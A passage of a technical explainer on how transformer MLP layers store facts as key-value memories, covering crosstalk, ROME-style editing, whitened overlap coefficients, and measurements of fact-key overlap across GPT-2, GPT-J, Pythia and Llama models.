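# Measuring superposition of stored facts in language model activations

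## How a transformer is thought to store facts, and what superposition means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Almost every current model uses the transformer design. Training on a very large body of text leaves factual knowledge in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a model given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" will very likely continue with "Seattle".

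A fact, in this line of work, consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (University of Washington, is located in, Seattle). No single weight stands for Seattle, so an engineer cannot find this fact by reading the weights. Researchers instead study the vectors (lists of numbers) that the network computes while it processes a text. The vector it computes at the end of a subject's name appears to work as an address for what training has stored about that subject. The addresses of different subjects overlap to some degree. Measuring the overlap is a way to learn how a network fits so many facts into a limited number of dimensions, and why correcting one fact can disturb another.

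### One fact on its way through the network

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block adds something to the vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The two parts of a block are attention, which moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. In GPT-type models, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) report in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that MLP layers contain about two thirds of all parameters.

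An MLP layer is a small network of its own, with one wide hidden layer. Leaving out biases and normalisation, it turns an incoming vector x into an output v in two steps:

k = σ(W_in x)

v = W k

The input matrix W_in maps x to a vector of hidden width d, which is 3,072 in GPT-2 Small and 16,384 in GPT-J. The function σ then acts separately on each of the d entries, or neurons, and the output matrix W maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. At the last token of a subject, the hidden vector k is the subject's key and the output v is its value.

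*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed the account of factual recall that most later work builds on. In the Space Needle example, when the network processes the last token of "Needle", attention has already brought in the earlier part of the name, so the vector at that position can identify the landmark. A middle MLP layer produces a key from this vector, and the layer's output matrix returns a value that encodes properties of the Space Needle. The words "is in downtown" come later and cannot influence this position, so the value has to be useful whatever question follows. Several middle layers add their values to the residual stream. Attention in the higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt, where the network converts it into next-token probabilities and gives "Seattle" the highest one. *Deep Learning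 Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the MLP layer's role with "Michael Jordan plays". At the token "Jordan", the layer combines the two names into one feature and then retrieves associations such as "plays basketball".

The evidence for this hypothesis about trained networks is good but incomplete. Meng and colleagues supported it by damaging the subject's vectors, then restoring individual activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Other researchers have since questioned how much such experiments reveal about where facts are stored. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a rival design that stores facts in the subjects' own vectors.

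The "keys" and "values" meant here are unrelated to those in attention. In 2021, Geva and colleagues interpreted MLP layers as memories neuron by neuron. Meng and colleagues later treated the whole hidden vector as one key, and the overlap measurements do the same.

### A matrix as a memory

The idea of storing many associations in one matrix is decades older than the transformer. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, proposed storing pairs of vectors by summing the outer products of the pairs. Anderson was modeling nerve cells, with each connection changing in proportion to the activity at its two ends.

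To store a pair (k, v), multiply every entry of v by every entry of k. The resulting grid of numbers is the outer product vkᵀ. The memory is the sum of the grids for all N pairs:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

Recall means multiplying W by one of the keys, say kⱼ. Each grid then contributes its value, scaled by the dot product of its key with kⱼ:

W kⱼ = (kⱼ · kⱼ) vⱼ + the sum over all i ≠ j of (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

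If the keys have length 1, the leading term equals the value that belongs to kⱼ. Kohonen called the remaining sum crosstalk. It vanishes when the keys are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), because their dot products are then zero.

A toy memory with keys of only two entries makes this concrete. Let the Space Needle have the key (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower the key (0, 1). Let the values have three entries, one each for Seattle, Paris and Rome, so that Seattle is (1, 0, 0). With these two facts in the matrix, the Space Needle's key returns (1, 0, 0), which is Seattle and nothing else. Now add the Colosseum, in Rome. Two dimensions have no room for a third direction at right angles to both existing keys, so its key has to overlap with at least one of them. With the key (0.6, 0.8), the memory returns the following:

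| Key | Seattle | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Eiffel Tower (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Colosseum (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

All three outputs now contain crosstalk, but the right city still has the highest score in every row. That is enough for a language model, which picks tokens by comparing scores. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, accordingly count a fact as stored when the output for its key matches the right value better than every rival value, and they call the difference in scores the margin. The Space Needle's margin is 0.4. If the memory then stores a fourth fact, the Pantheon in Rome, with the key (0.8, 0.6), the Space Needle's key returns 1 for Seattle and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for Rome. The crosstalk has added up to more than the correct score, so the memory places the Space Needle in Rome. Even a small positive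 margin may not be enough for reliable recall. When Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing MLP layers into a small transformer, recall lagged until the margins were well above zero, because attention delivers slightly distorted inputs.

Training does not assemble W by adding outer products, and a better rule is to choose the matrix that minimises the total squared error between the values it returns and the values it should return. *Factual Association*, a set of course notes by Kowshik and Feucht (2024), describes this version, and Meng and colleagues adopt it. The least-squares matrix recalls every pair exactly as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others, even if the keys overlap. For the Space Needle and the Colosseum alone, a Seattle row of (1, −0.75) and a Rome row of (0, 1.25) give exact recall, although the two keys have a dot product of 0.6. Overlap between raw keys therefore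 does not prove crosstalk. Once there are more keys than dimensions, however, some keys must be weighted sums of others, and no matrix can give them all arbitrary values without error.

Garcia and colleagues connect the two versions by proving that an MLP layer is equivalent to a sum of outer products over stored examples, if one first corrects the keys for their covariance (the tendency of certain entries to be large together). The measure of overlap between facts uses the same kind of correction.

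### Superposition and nearly orthogonal directions

Superposition means representing more items than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularized the term in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where they trained very small networks on artificial data. The items were features, roughly the separate properties of an input that a network might detect. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually present together, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

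Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present also registers at about 0.31 of its strength along each neighbouring direction. This noise, which results from superposition, stays low when few features are present at once, and a nonlinear function can filter some of it out. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far their findings carry over to real networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output layers of four families of open models, where each token of the vocabulary has its own vector, and found more than fifty thousand tokens sharing at most a few thousand dimensions. Those vectors represent tokens, so this finding is not direct evidence about the keys of facts.

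High-dimensional space has room for such crowding. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number grows exponentially with d if the cosine of the angle between any two only has to stay below some small fixed number. Even random directions are usually close to perpendicular. If the space is rotated so that one of two random unit vectors points along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also derives. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the full distribution of the angles, including the extremes. In three dimensions 1/√d is 0.58, which is some 35 degrees away from a right angle. At the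 hidden width of GPT-2 Small it is 0.018, or about one degree away, and at that of GPT-J it is 0.008, or less than half a degree.

Liu and colleagues cite a 1974 bound showing that when there are many more unit vectors than dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 1/√d or more in absolute value, where d is the number of dimensions. Unrelated directions also produce cosines of about this size, so careful arrangement cannot improve much on chance. A measured cosine near 1/√d is therefore not evidence that training has pushed the vectors apart.

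The small overlaps between keys still add up when a memory recalls a value. With N random keys of length 1 in d dimensions, the crosstalk in a recalled value is typically about √(N/d) times as long as the value, so the two are about equally long at N = d. The correct value can still be identified because the crosstalk is spread over many wrong values, with little of it on any one of them. Garcia and colleagues show that, for keys and values in random directions, the number of facts an MLP layer can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters. But vectors in real language models are not spread evenly in all directions, and in the same analysis capacity falls as the keys point in more similar directions.

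### Three claims that go by one name

Discussions of superposition often run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

There is strong evidence that single neurons respond to many unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain each of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model with a short description written by GPT-4. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia models that fire on long lists of unrelated phrases.

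Another claim is that features share directions because there are more features than dimensions. This is superposition as Elhage and colleagues defined it. It would explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents one feature by the direction (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are not in superposition because their directions are orthogonal.

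The remaining claim is that the keys of different facts overlap, and measuring the superposition of stored facts means testing this claim. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls this overlap knowledge superposition and distinguishes it from earlier work on neurons. The paper presents it as the same concept that Elhage and colleagues had in mind, but this is open to doubt, because keys can also overlap through composition, in which a network describes an object by combining independent features. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes composition from superposition. For example, if a code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, the vectors for a red circle and a red square overlap because both are red, yet the code contains no superposition. Similarly, the keys of two Seattle landmarks could overlap because both are in Seattle.

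### What it means to edit a fact

The main measure of overlap comes from work on correcting a model's facts without retraining it. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single output matrix, W. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes the subject's key, averaged over several short random texts placed before the name, and searches for a value that makes the model predict "Paris". It then adds one outer product to W, so that the old key returns the new value while the values for other keys change as little as possible. In the toy memory with three facts, a crude version of this edit adds the outer product of (Paris − Seattle) with the Space Needle's key. The Space Needle's scores become 0 for Seattle, 1 for Paris and 0.6 for Rome, as intended. The Eiffel Tower's key is orthogonal to the edited one, so its scores don't change. The Colosseum's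 key has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited key, so it receives 0.6 of the change. Its score for Paris rises from 0.8 to 1.4, above the 1 for Rome, and the memory now places the Colosseum in Paris too. Such a change in one fact's value, caused by editing or storing another, is called interference. ROME reduces interference by taking the covariance of the keys into account, but it handles only one fact at a time, and Hu and colleagues report that models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. They traced the damage to a coefficient that determines what share of an edit to one key reaches another, and they used this coefficient as their measure of overlap.

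## From the formula for editing a fact to a measure of overlap

With ROME, the share of an edit that reaches another fact is the overlap coefficient, which follows from ROME's update formula in a few lines of algebra. For the crude edit to the toy memory, that share was the plain dot product of the two keys.

### The least-squares edit

Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys that a layer already stores, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that the output matrix W minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero, which gives

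W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

An edit to fact i calls for a new matrix Ŵ that keeps this error as small as possible under one equality constraint: the key kᵢ must return the new value vᵢ*, so Ŵkᵢ = vᵢ*. The standard method for such problems adds the constraint to the error with an unknown weight for each entry of the value. These weights, the Lagrange multipliers, form a vector Λ. Setting the derivative to zero now gives

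Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵢᵀ

Subtracting the earlier equation removes V, so an editor does not have to know the values already in the layer. With C = KKᵀ, the covariance matrix of the keys, what remains is (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵢᵀ. If C has an inverse, the update is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ

The constraint fixes Λ. Multiplying both sides by kᵢ and setting the result equal to vᵢ* gives

Λ = δᵢ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ), where δᵢ = vᵢ* − Wkᵢ

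The vector δᵢ is the difference between the edited fact's new and old values. As in the toy memory, the edit adds a single outer product, but with C⁻¹kᵢ in place of kᵢ. Kowshik and Feucht call C⁻¹kᵢ the "unskewed" direction of the key.

Nobody has a list of the keys that a trained model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the hidden vectors at every token of sampled Wikipedia articles, not only at the names of subjects. They average over tokens instead of summing, which doesn't change the edit because the constant factor cancels between C⁻¹ and Λ. The derivation also assumes that a trained W is the least-squares solution for these keys, which is less clear.

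The same formula can be derived without that assumption. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard methods as choosing, among all changes to W that have the desired effect on the edited key, the one that changes the layer's outputs least, measured by the average squared change over the reference text. For a single exact edit, the solution is the update above for any initial W.

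### The share that reaches another fact

Now apply the edited matrix to the key of a different fact, j:

Ŵkⱼ = Wkⱼ + (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) δᵢ

The fraction in brackets is a single number, and Hu and colleagues call it p:

p(i,j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

So an edit to fact i changes the value of fact j by p(i,j) times δᵢ. For the edited fact itself, the coefficient p(i,i) is 1, as the constraint requires.

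The three landmarks of the toy memory show how this differs from the crude edit. If the reference text consists of their three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), once each, summing the outer products gives a matrix C with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), and C⁻¹ times the Space Needle's key is (0.82, −0.24). The Space Needle's overlap coefficient is then 0.30/0.82 = 0.37 with the Colosseum and −0.24/0.82 = −0.29 with the Eiffel Tower, whereas the crude edit passed on 0.6 of the change to the Colosseum and none to the Eiffel Tower. The sum of the squared shares falls from 0.36 to 0.22, the lowest possible for any edit with the same effect on the Space Needle.

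The answers nevertheless get worse. The Colosseum's score for Paris rises to 1.17, still above its score of 1 for Rome. The Eiffel Tower's score for Paris drops from 1 to 0.71, below its score of 0.8 for Rome. The memory now misplaces two landmarks, where the crude edit misplaced one. A least-squares edit minimises the squared changes in values, which does not necessarily minimise the number of wrong answers.

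### The sum over many edits

Hu and colleagues extended the formula to a series of edits in one layer, with C held fixed. Number the edits 1 to n in order, and let δᵢ be the difference between the new value at step i and the value that the matrix returned just before that step. For an original fact j that nobody edits, the total change in value after n edits is

p(1,j) δ₁ + p(2,j) δ₂ + … + p(n,j) δₙ

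A fact edited at step m has its intended value immediately afterwards, and only later edits disturb it. By the end, its value has moved away from the intended one by

p(m+1,m) δₘ₊₁ + … + p(n,m) δₙ

The most recent edit is therefore exact, while later edits have had the most chances to distort the earliest one. The edits don't change the keys, because the model computes the keys before applying the edited matrix.

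Repairing the damage from an edit can cause further damage. In the toy memory, a second edit could restore the Colosseum's old value, using a difference −0.37 times that of the first edit. Because the Colosseum's overlap coefficient with the Space Needle is 0.6, the second edit would also undo 0.6 × 0.37, or 22%, of the Space Needle's correction.

If every coefficient between different facts were zero, both sums would be zero and editing would be lossless. Hu and colleagues treat lossless editing and zero overlap as equivalent. This is right for a single edit, but many edits can be lossless despite overlap if the terms cancel, which is possible because coefficients can have either sign and the differences can point in different directions. A model with more facts than hidden dimensions also cannot have zero overlap among all of them.

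### Whitening

The inverse covariance matrix in the formula makes p look unlike an ordinary measure of similarity. But C is symmetric, so its inverse is the product of two identical symmetric matrices, C⁻¹ = C^(−1/2) C^(−1/2). Applying one of them to each key gives the whitened keys uᵢ = C^(−1/2)kᵢ and uⱼ = C^(−1/2)kⱼ, and the coefficient becomes

p(i,j) = (uᵢ · uⱼ) / ‖uᵢ‖²

This is the dot product of two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the edited fact's whitened key. It is zero exactly when the whitened keys are at right angles.

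Raw keys vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and their entries tend to be large together. The keys of ordinary text can therefore be pictured as a cloud of points shaped like a stretched and tilted ellipsoid. Whitening makes this cloud equally wide in all directions. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) rotates the cloud until its long and short axes line up with the coordinate axes, divides each coordinate by its typical size, and rotates the cloud back. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) explains that there are several ways to whiten, and that one can leave out the final rotation or add another. Rotations do not change dot products, so p is the same in each case.

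C is uncentred, meaning that its entries are averages of products with no mean subtracted. A component that all keys share therefore counts as variation, and whitening shrinks it. Without whitening, such a component can raise the raw cosine of every pair, including pairs of unrelated facts.

Feucht asks why C⁻¹ appears only once in ROME's update, and whether an editor has to undo the whitening before changing the weights. C⁻¹ appears once because it is the product of two factors of C^(−1/2). One whitens the key of the edited fact, and the other whitens any key that later arrives at the layer. The update doesn't whiten the values it returns, so the editor has nothing to undo.

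Whitening also fixes the typical size of a fact's overlap with ordinary text. Over the reference text, whitened keys have an average square of 1 in each of the d directions, so their average squared length is d. The dot product of uᵢ with the whitened key of an ordinary token then has an average square of ‖uᵢ‖². Dividing by ‖uᵢ‖⁴, as the definition of p requires, gives an average squared overlap of 1/‖uᵢ‖². If uᵢ has the average squared length d, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore 1/√d. Random directions have the same typical cosine, but here the value follows from the definition of C, whatever the model has learned. It need not hold for pairs of facts, because subjects' keys may be distributed differently from those of ordinary tokens.

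### An example in two dimensions

Let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The first entry of a key then has a typical size of 2 and the second a typical size of 1, and whitening simply halves the first entry. Take three keys:

- a = (2, 1), which whitens to (1, 1)
- b = (2, −1), which whitens to (1, −1)
- c = (4, 0), which whitens to (2, 0)

The raw keys a and b have a dot product of 3 and squared lengths of 5, so their cosine is 0.6. After whitening, their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. This makes p zero in both directions, so an edit to a does not affect b. The raw keys looked similar only because both have a large first entry, as most keys in this reference text do.

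After whitening, the dot product of a and c is 2, the squared length of a is 2, and the squared length of c is 4, so p(a,c) = 2/2 = 1 and p(c,a) = 2/4 = 0.5. An edit to a moves c by the full difference, whereas an edit to c moves a by half of it. Because the overlap coefficient is not symmetric, an overlap matrix contains two numbers for every pair of facts.

The example also shows that two different keys can have a coefficient of 1. Whitened a and c are 45 degrees apart, and p(a,c) reaches 1 only because c is longer. One value close to 1 is therefore not enough to show that two facts have similar keys, although Hu and colleagues read such values as a sign that they do. If p(i,j) and p(j,i) both equal 1, the whitened keys must be identical.

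p can also be greater than 1 or negative, unlike an ordinary fraction. A key of (6, 0) whitens to (3, 0), and an edit to a moves that key's value by 1.5 times the difference, which is more than the edited fact's own value moves. A key of (2, −2) whitens to (1, −2), which gives a coefficient of −0.5, so its value moves in the opposite direction to the edit. The raw cosine between that key and a is positive, at 0.32, so whitening can change even the sign of an overlap.

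Multiplying the coefficients for the two directions removes the asymmetry:

p(i,j) × p(j,i) = (uᵢ · uⱼ)² / (‖uᵢ‖² ‖uⱼ‖²)

The right-hand side is the square of the whitened cosine, the cosine of the angle between the two whitened keys. For a and c, the product of the coefficients is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the whitened cosine is √0.5, or about 0.71, which is the cosine of 45 degrees. The ratio of the coefficients depends only on the lengths of the whitened keys: p(i,j)/p(j,i) = ‖uⱼ‖²/‖uᵢ‖².

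These identities let us recover angles from published coefficients. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Hu and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.98 for how much an edit to the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky carries over to the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and 0.87 for the reverse. Their text describes the pair's values as above 0.95, which is true only of the first. The product is 0.853, so the whitened cosine is about 0.92 and the angle about 23 degrees. The ratio is 1.13, so Bukovsky's whitened key is about 6% longer than Mayakovsky's. The two keys are close but distinct, although the larger coefficient alone could suggest that they are nearly identical.

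### Other ways to measure the same overlap

Several related measures are in use, and they can give quite different values for the same pair of keys. *Keys to Robust Edits*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), uses the unnormalized whitened dot product kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ and calls it "whiten similarity". The table applies four measures to the keys of the two-dimensional example.

| Measure | Formula | a and b | a and c | Effect of tripling C |
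|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | kᵢ·kⱼ / (‖kᵢ‖ ‖kⱼ‖) | 0.6 | 0.89 | none |
| Whitened cosine | uᵢ·uⱼ / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖) | 0 | 0.71 | none |
| Whiten similarity | uᵢ·uⱼ | 0 | 2 | falls to a third |
| Overlap coefficient p | uᵢ·uⱼ / ‖uᵢ‖² | 0 | 1 for an edit to a, 0.5 for an edit to c | none |

The last column matters because papers sometimes write C as a sum and sometimes as an average. Replacing an average over 100,000 tokens with a sum makes every whiten similarity 100,000 times smaller and leaves p unchanged. In Llama-2, Yan and colleagues found a whiten similarity of 3,898.8 between "Michael Jordan" and a passage ending in "Kobe". If C is an average, this is less than the average similarity of a token in ordinary text to itself, which equals the hidden width (11,008 in the 7-billion-parameter model). If the key for "Michael Jordan" had that average similarity to itself, p would be about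 0.35. When Yan and colleagues compare subjects with their paraphrases, they divide by the subject's similarity to itself, which turns their measure into p.

The appropriate measure depends on how the weights change. The coefficient p applies to ROME-type edits. A plain gradient step on W for one example instead adds a multiple of an outer product with the raw key, without C, so its effect on another key is proportional to the raw dot product. Consistent with this, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain cosine between keys of length 1 to explain how new facts displace old ones during fine-tuning.

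Recurrent layers, which compress the preceding text into a matrix of fixed size, provide a close parallel. *Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) defines the "confusion" between two keys as the change at one key divided by the change at the key being written. This ratio has the same form as the absolute value of p, with a matrix of the memory's remaining uncertainty in place of C⁻¹. Repeated writing lowers the uncertainty in the directions already used, much as C⁻¹ is small in directions common in ordinary text. In one example, two keys have a raw overlap of 0.77, and after repeated writes at one key, the confusion caused by the next write at the other falls to 0.246. In simpler layers that write along the raw key, the confusion stays at 0.77.

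MEMIT, the successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, replaces the exact constraint with a compromise between storing the new facts and preserving the old ones. Its update contains (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where K now holds the keys of the edited facts. For a single edit, this term shrinks the change to the edited fact and the change to every other fact by the same factor, so their ratio is still p. In a batch, the edited keys also affect one another's updates, so p for separate pairs no longer gives the exact result.

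Liu, Si and colleagues argue against using the covariance matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found an average raw cosine of 0.04 between keys of different subjects, and of 0.88 to 0.92 between keys of the same fact in different kinds of prompt. Because C⁻¹ magnifies differences in directions where ordinary keys barely vary, it can turn a slight change of wording into a large change in the returned value. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced this unwanted change from about 26.1 to 17.4. This is a good reason to distrust whitening in rarely used directions, where errors in estimating C also have the largest effect. The claim that raw keys are already orthogonal enough is weaker, because an average of 0.04 is compatible with a few pairs that overlap strongly, and small overlaps add up over many edits. Raw overlap also does not describe what ROME does, since ROME uses C⁻¹, and an editor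 that drops C needs a different coefficient with the identity matrix in place of C⁻¹.

### What the coefficient leaves out

The overlap coefficient p(i,j) depends only on two keys and C, but the disturbance is p(i,j) times δᵢ. An overlap of 0.1 can therefore do as much damage as an overlap of 1 if the change in value is ten times as large. For batches of edits, *AnyEdit++* (2026) gives an upper bound on the crosstalk at one key by multiplying the length of each other edit's change by the size of its overlap and adding up the results. Yan and colleagues found that values in Llama-2 are much longer after a ROME edit than before, so the lengths of these changes are not negligible.

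The effect of an overlap also depends on what the values contain. In the toy memory, a share of −0.29 was enough to misplace the Eiffel Tower because the edit lowered the tower's score for Paris, which had led Rome by only 0.2. If the edit had instead changed the Space Needle's height, and the memory stored heights in separate entries of the value, the same overlap would have left every city score unchanged.

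Finally, p covers only the output of one MLP layer, not what happens between there and the predicted token. Yan and colleagues derive a limit on how much overlap an unrelated fact can tolerate, using a simplified model in which a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output. The limit is higher when the correct answer has a larger lead over the edit's new answer, and lower when the inserted value is longer or attention passes it on more strongly. The same edit can therefore change the model's answer for one fact but not for another with the same overlap coefficient.

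## Running the measurement on real models, and what it found

Computing an overlap coefficient requires two keys and a covariance matrix, which anyone who can run an open-weights model can obtain. Hu and colleagues computed these coefficients for the same 128 facts in eleven models. Their results are still the main evidence on how much the keys of different facts overlap.

### The recipe

The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. Each record has a prompt about a subject, the true answer, and a false answer for an editor to insert. Hu and colleagues ignored the false answers, since they only wanted to record keys. Their procedure has six steps:

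1. Give the CounterFact prompts to all the models, and keep the facts that every model completes correctly.
2. Draw 128 of these facts at random.
3. Run each model on each fact, and record the key at the last token of the subject in every MLP layer. For "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", this is the hidden vector at the end of "Darrieux".
4. For each layer, estimate C from the hidden vectors that the model produces on English Wikipedia text, without subtracting the mean.
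5. Compute p(i,j) for every ordered pair of facts, and enter it in row i and column j of a 128 by 128 table, the overlap matrix P.
6. Remove the diagonal, where every entry is 1 by definition, and plot the rest.

Each matrix has 16,384 entries. Removing the diagonal leaves 16,256, two for each of the 8,128 pairs of facts. Hu and colleagues considered 128 facts enough because the shape of the distribution had stopped changing by that sample size. The computation fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

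The models date from 2019 to 2024. For comparison with the measured overlaps, the last column of the table gives the typical cosine between two random directions at each hidden width.

| Model | Released | Parameters | MLP layers | Hidden width d | 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2019 | 124 million | 12 | 3,072 | 0.018 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2019 | 355 million | 24 | 4,096 | 0.016 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2019 | 774 million | 36 | 5,120 | 0.014 |
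| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | 28 | 16,384 | 0.008 |
| Pythia-1B | 2023 | 1 billion | 16 | 8,192 | 0.011 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2023 | 2.8 billion | 32 | 10,240 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2023 | 6.9 billion | 32 | 16,384 | 0.008 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 32 | 11,008 | 0.010 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2023 | 13 billion | 40 | 13,824 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 32 | 14,336 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 32 | 14,336 | 0.008 |

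The models have 316 MLP layers in total, so the full measurement consists of 316 matrices, which together have about 5.1 million off-diagonal entries. The Llama models compute the key differently, by multiplying two hidden vectors entry by entry, but the output matrix acts on it in the same way.

Every matrix uses the same facts, so a given cell of P always refers to the same pair, and one can follow that pair from layer to layer and from model to model. However, the sample contains only facts that GPT-2 Small gets right. Many of these are easy, and in some the subject's name gives away the answer (Nokia makes the Nokia N70). The results may therefore not hold for obscure facts, which make up much of the facts stored in a larger model. The sample also contains near-duplicates. For example, the University of Washington appears as both "based in" and "located in" Seattle.

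Unlike ROME, which averages a subject's key over several texts, Hu and colleagues describe taking each key from a single sentence.

### Most overlaps are close to zero

If no keys overlapped, P would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Hu and colleagues report nonzero entries off the diagonal in every layer of every model. The appendix of their preprint shows the matrices for the three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, which together have 100 of the 316 layers. They left out the other models' matrices because of upload limits and offer them on request.

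Even random directions produce nonzero entries, so it matters how large the entries are and how often large ones occur. Hu and colleagues plotted the off-diagonal entries as a smoothed histogram (a kernel density estimate). The curves are centred on zero, with a sharp peak and heavy tails. Large overlaps are rare, but far more common than in a normal distribution with the same variance.

They conclude from the peak that models tend to store different facts in orthogonal directions, and from the spread around it that models lack the capacity to do so completely. The tails are strong evidence of overlap. Among 8,128 pairs of random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.07 at the hidden width of GPT-2 Small and about 0.03 at that of GPT-J. The largest coefficients between different subjects in these models are above 0.9, so chance cannot explain them. The peak is weaker evidence for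 the rest of the interpretation, because random directions would also produce a peak.

### The pairs that overlap most

Hu and colleagues list the 20 highest off-diagonal entries at layer 0, the first layer, for four of the models. Seven pairs of facts appear in all four lists. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the share of an edit to the first fact that reaches the second fact, and the second number is the share in the opposite direction.

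| Pair of facts | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington (based in) / University of Washington (located in) | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Croatia / Independent State of Croatia | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.98, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Afghanistan / Kingdom of Afghanistan | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.98, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 |
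| Patrick Rambaud / Pierre Trabaud | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Vladimir Mayakovsky / Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov / Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.90, 0.83 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 / Windows 8.1 | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.86, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.71 | 1.00, 1.00 |

In GPT-J, these seven pairs account for 14 entries of 1.00, because each pair is counted in both orders. The next entry, from Windows 2000 to the Honda S2000, a sports car, is 0.13, and the 20th is 0.07. The GPT-2 models have no such gap. All 20 listed entries are at least 0.61 in GPT-2 Small and at least 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Large, 16 entries are 0.50 or higher, and the 17th is 0.41.

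A pair of different facts with a coefficient close to 1 is a collision. In GPT-J the coefficients are 1.00 in both directions, so the whitened keys of each pair are identical or nearly so, at most about 6 degrees apart after allowing for rounding. The smaller models also have some coefficients that are high in only one direction. In GPT-2 Medium, the coefficient from Internet Explorer 5 to Internet Explorer 6 is 0.94, but the reverse coefficient is not in the top 20, so it cannot be much above 0.53. The cosine between the two whitened keys is therefore at most about 0.71, so they are at least about 45 degrees apart. The 0.94 comes largely from the difference in their lengths.

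Hu and colleagues interpret the persistent pairs in the lists as closely related knowledge, on which the first MLP layer performs similar or identical operations. They also take the drop from 1.00 to 0.13 as a sign that larger models can make finer distinctions between facts.

The first conclusion fits some of the pairs. Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia are close in meaning, and Mayakovsky and Bukovsky both spoke Russian. But the Nokia N70 and the Nokia N80 are at least as closely related as Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1, which come from rival companies. The Nokia pair's coefficient is 0.61 in GPT-2 Small and 0.56 in GPT-2 Medium, but in GPT-J the pair is outside the top 20, so its coefficient can't be above about 0.07. Being related is therefore not enough to keep two keys' coefficient high in a larger model. The names in the persistent pairs also tend to end in the same letters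 or digits, which suggests that the 
explanation may instead be how models split names into tokens.

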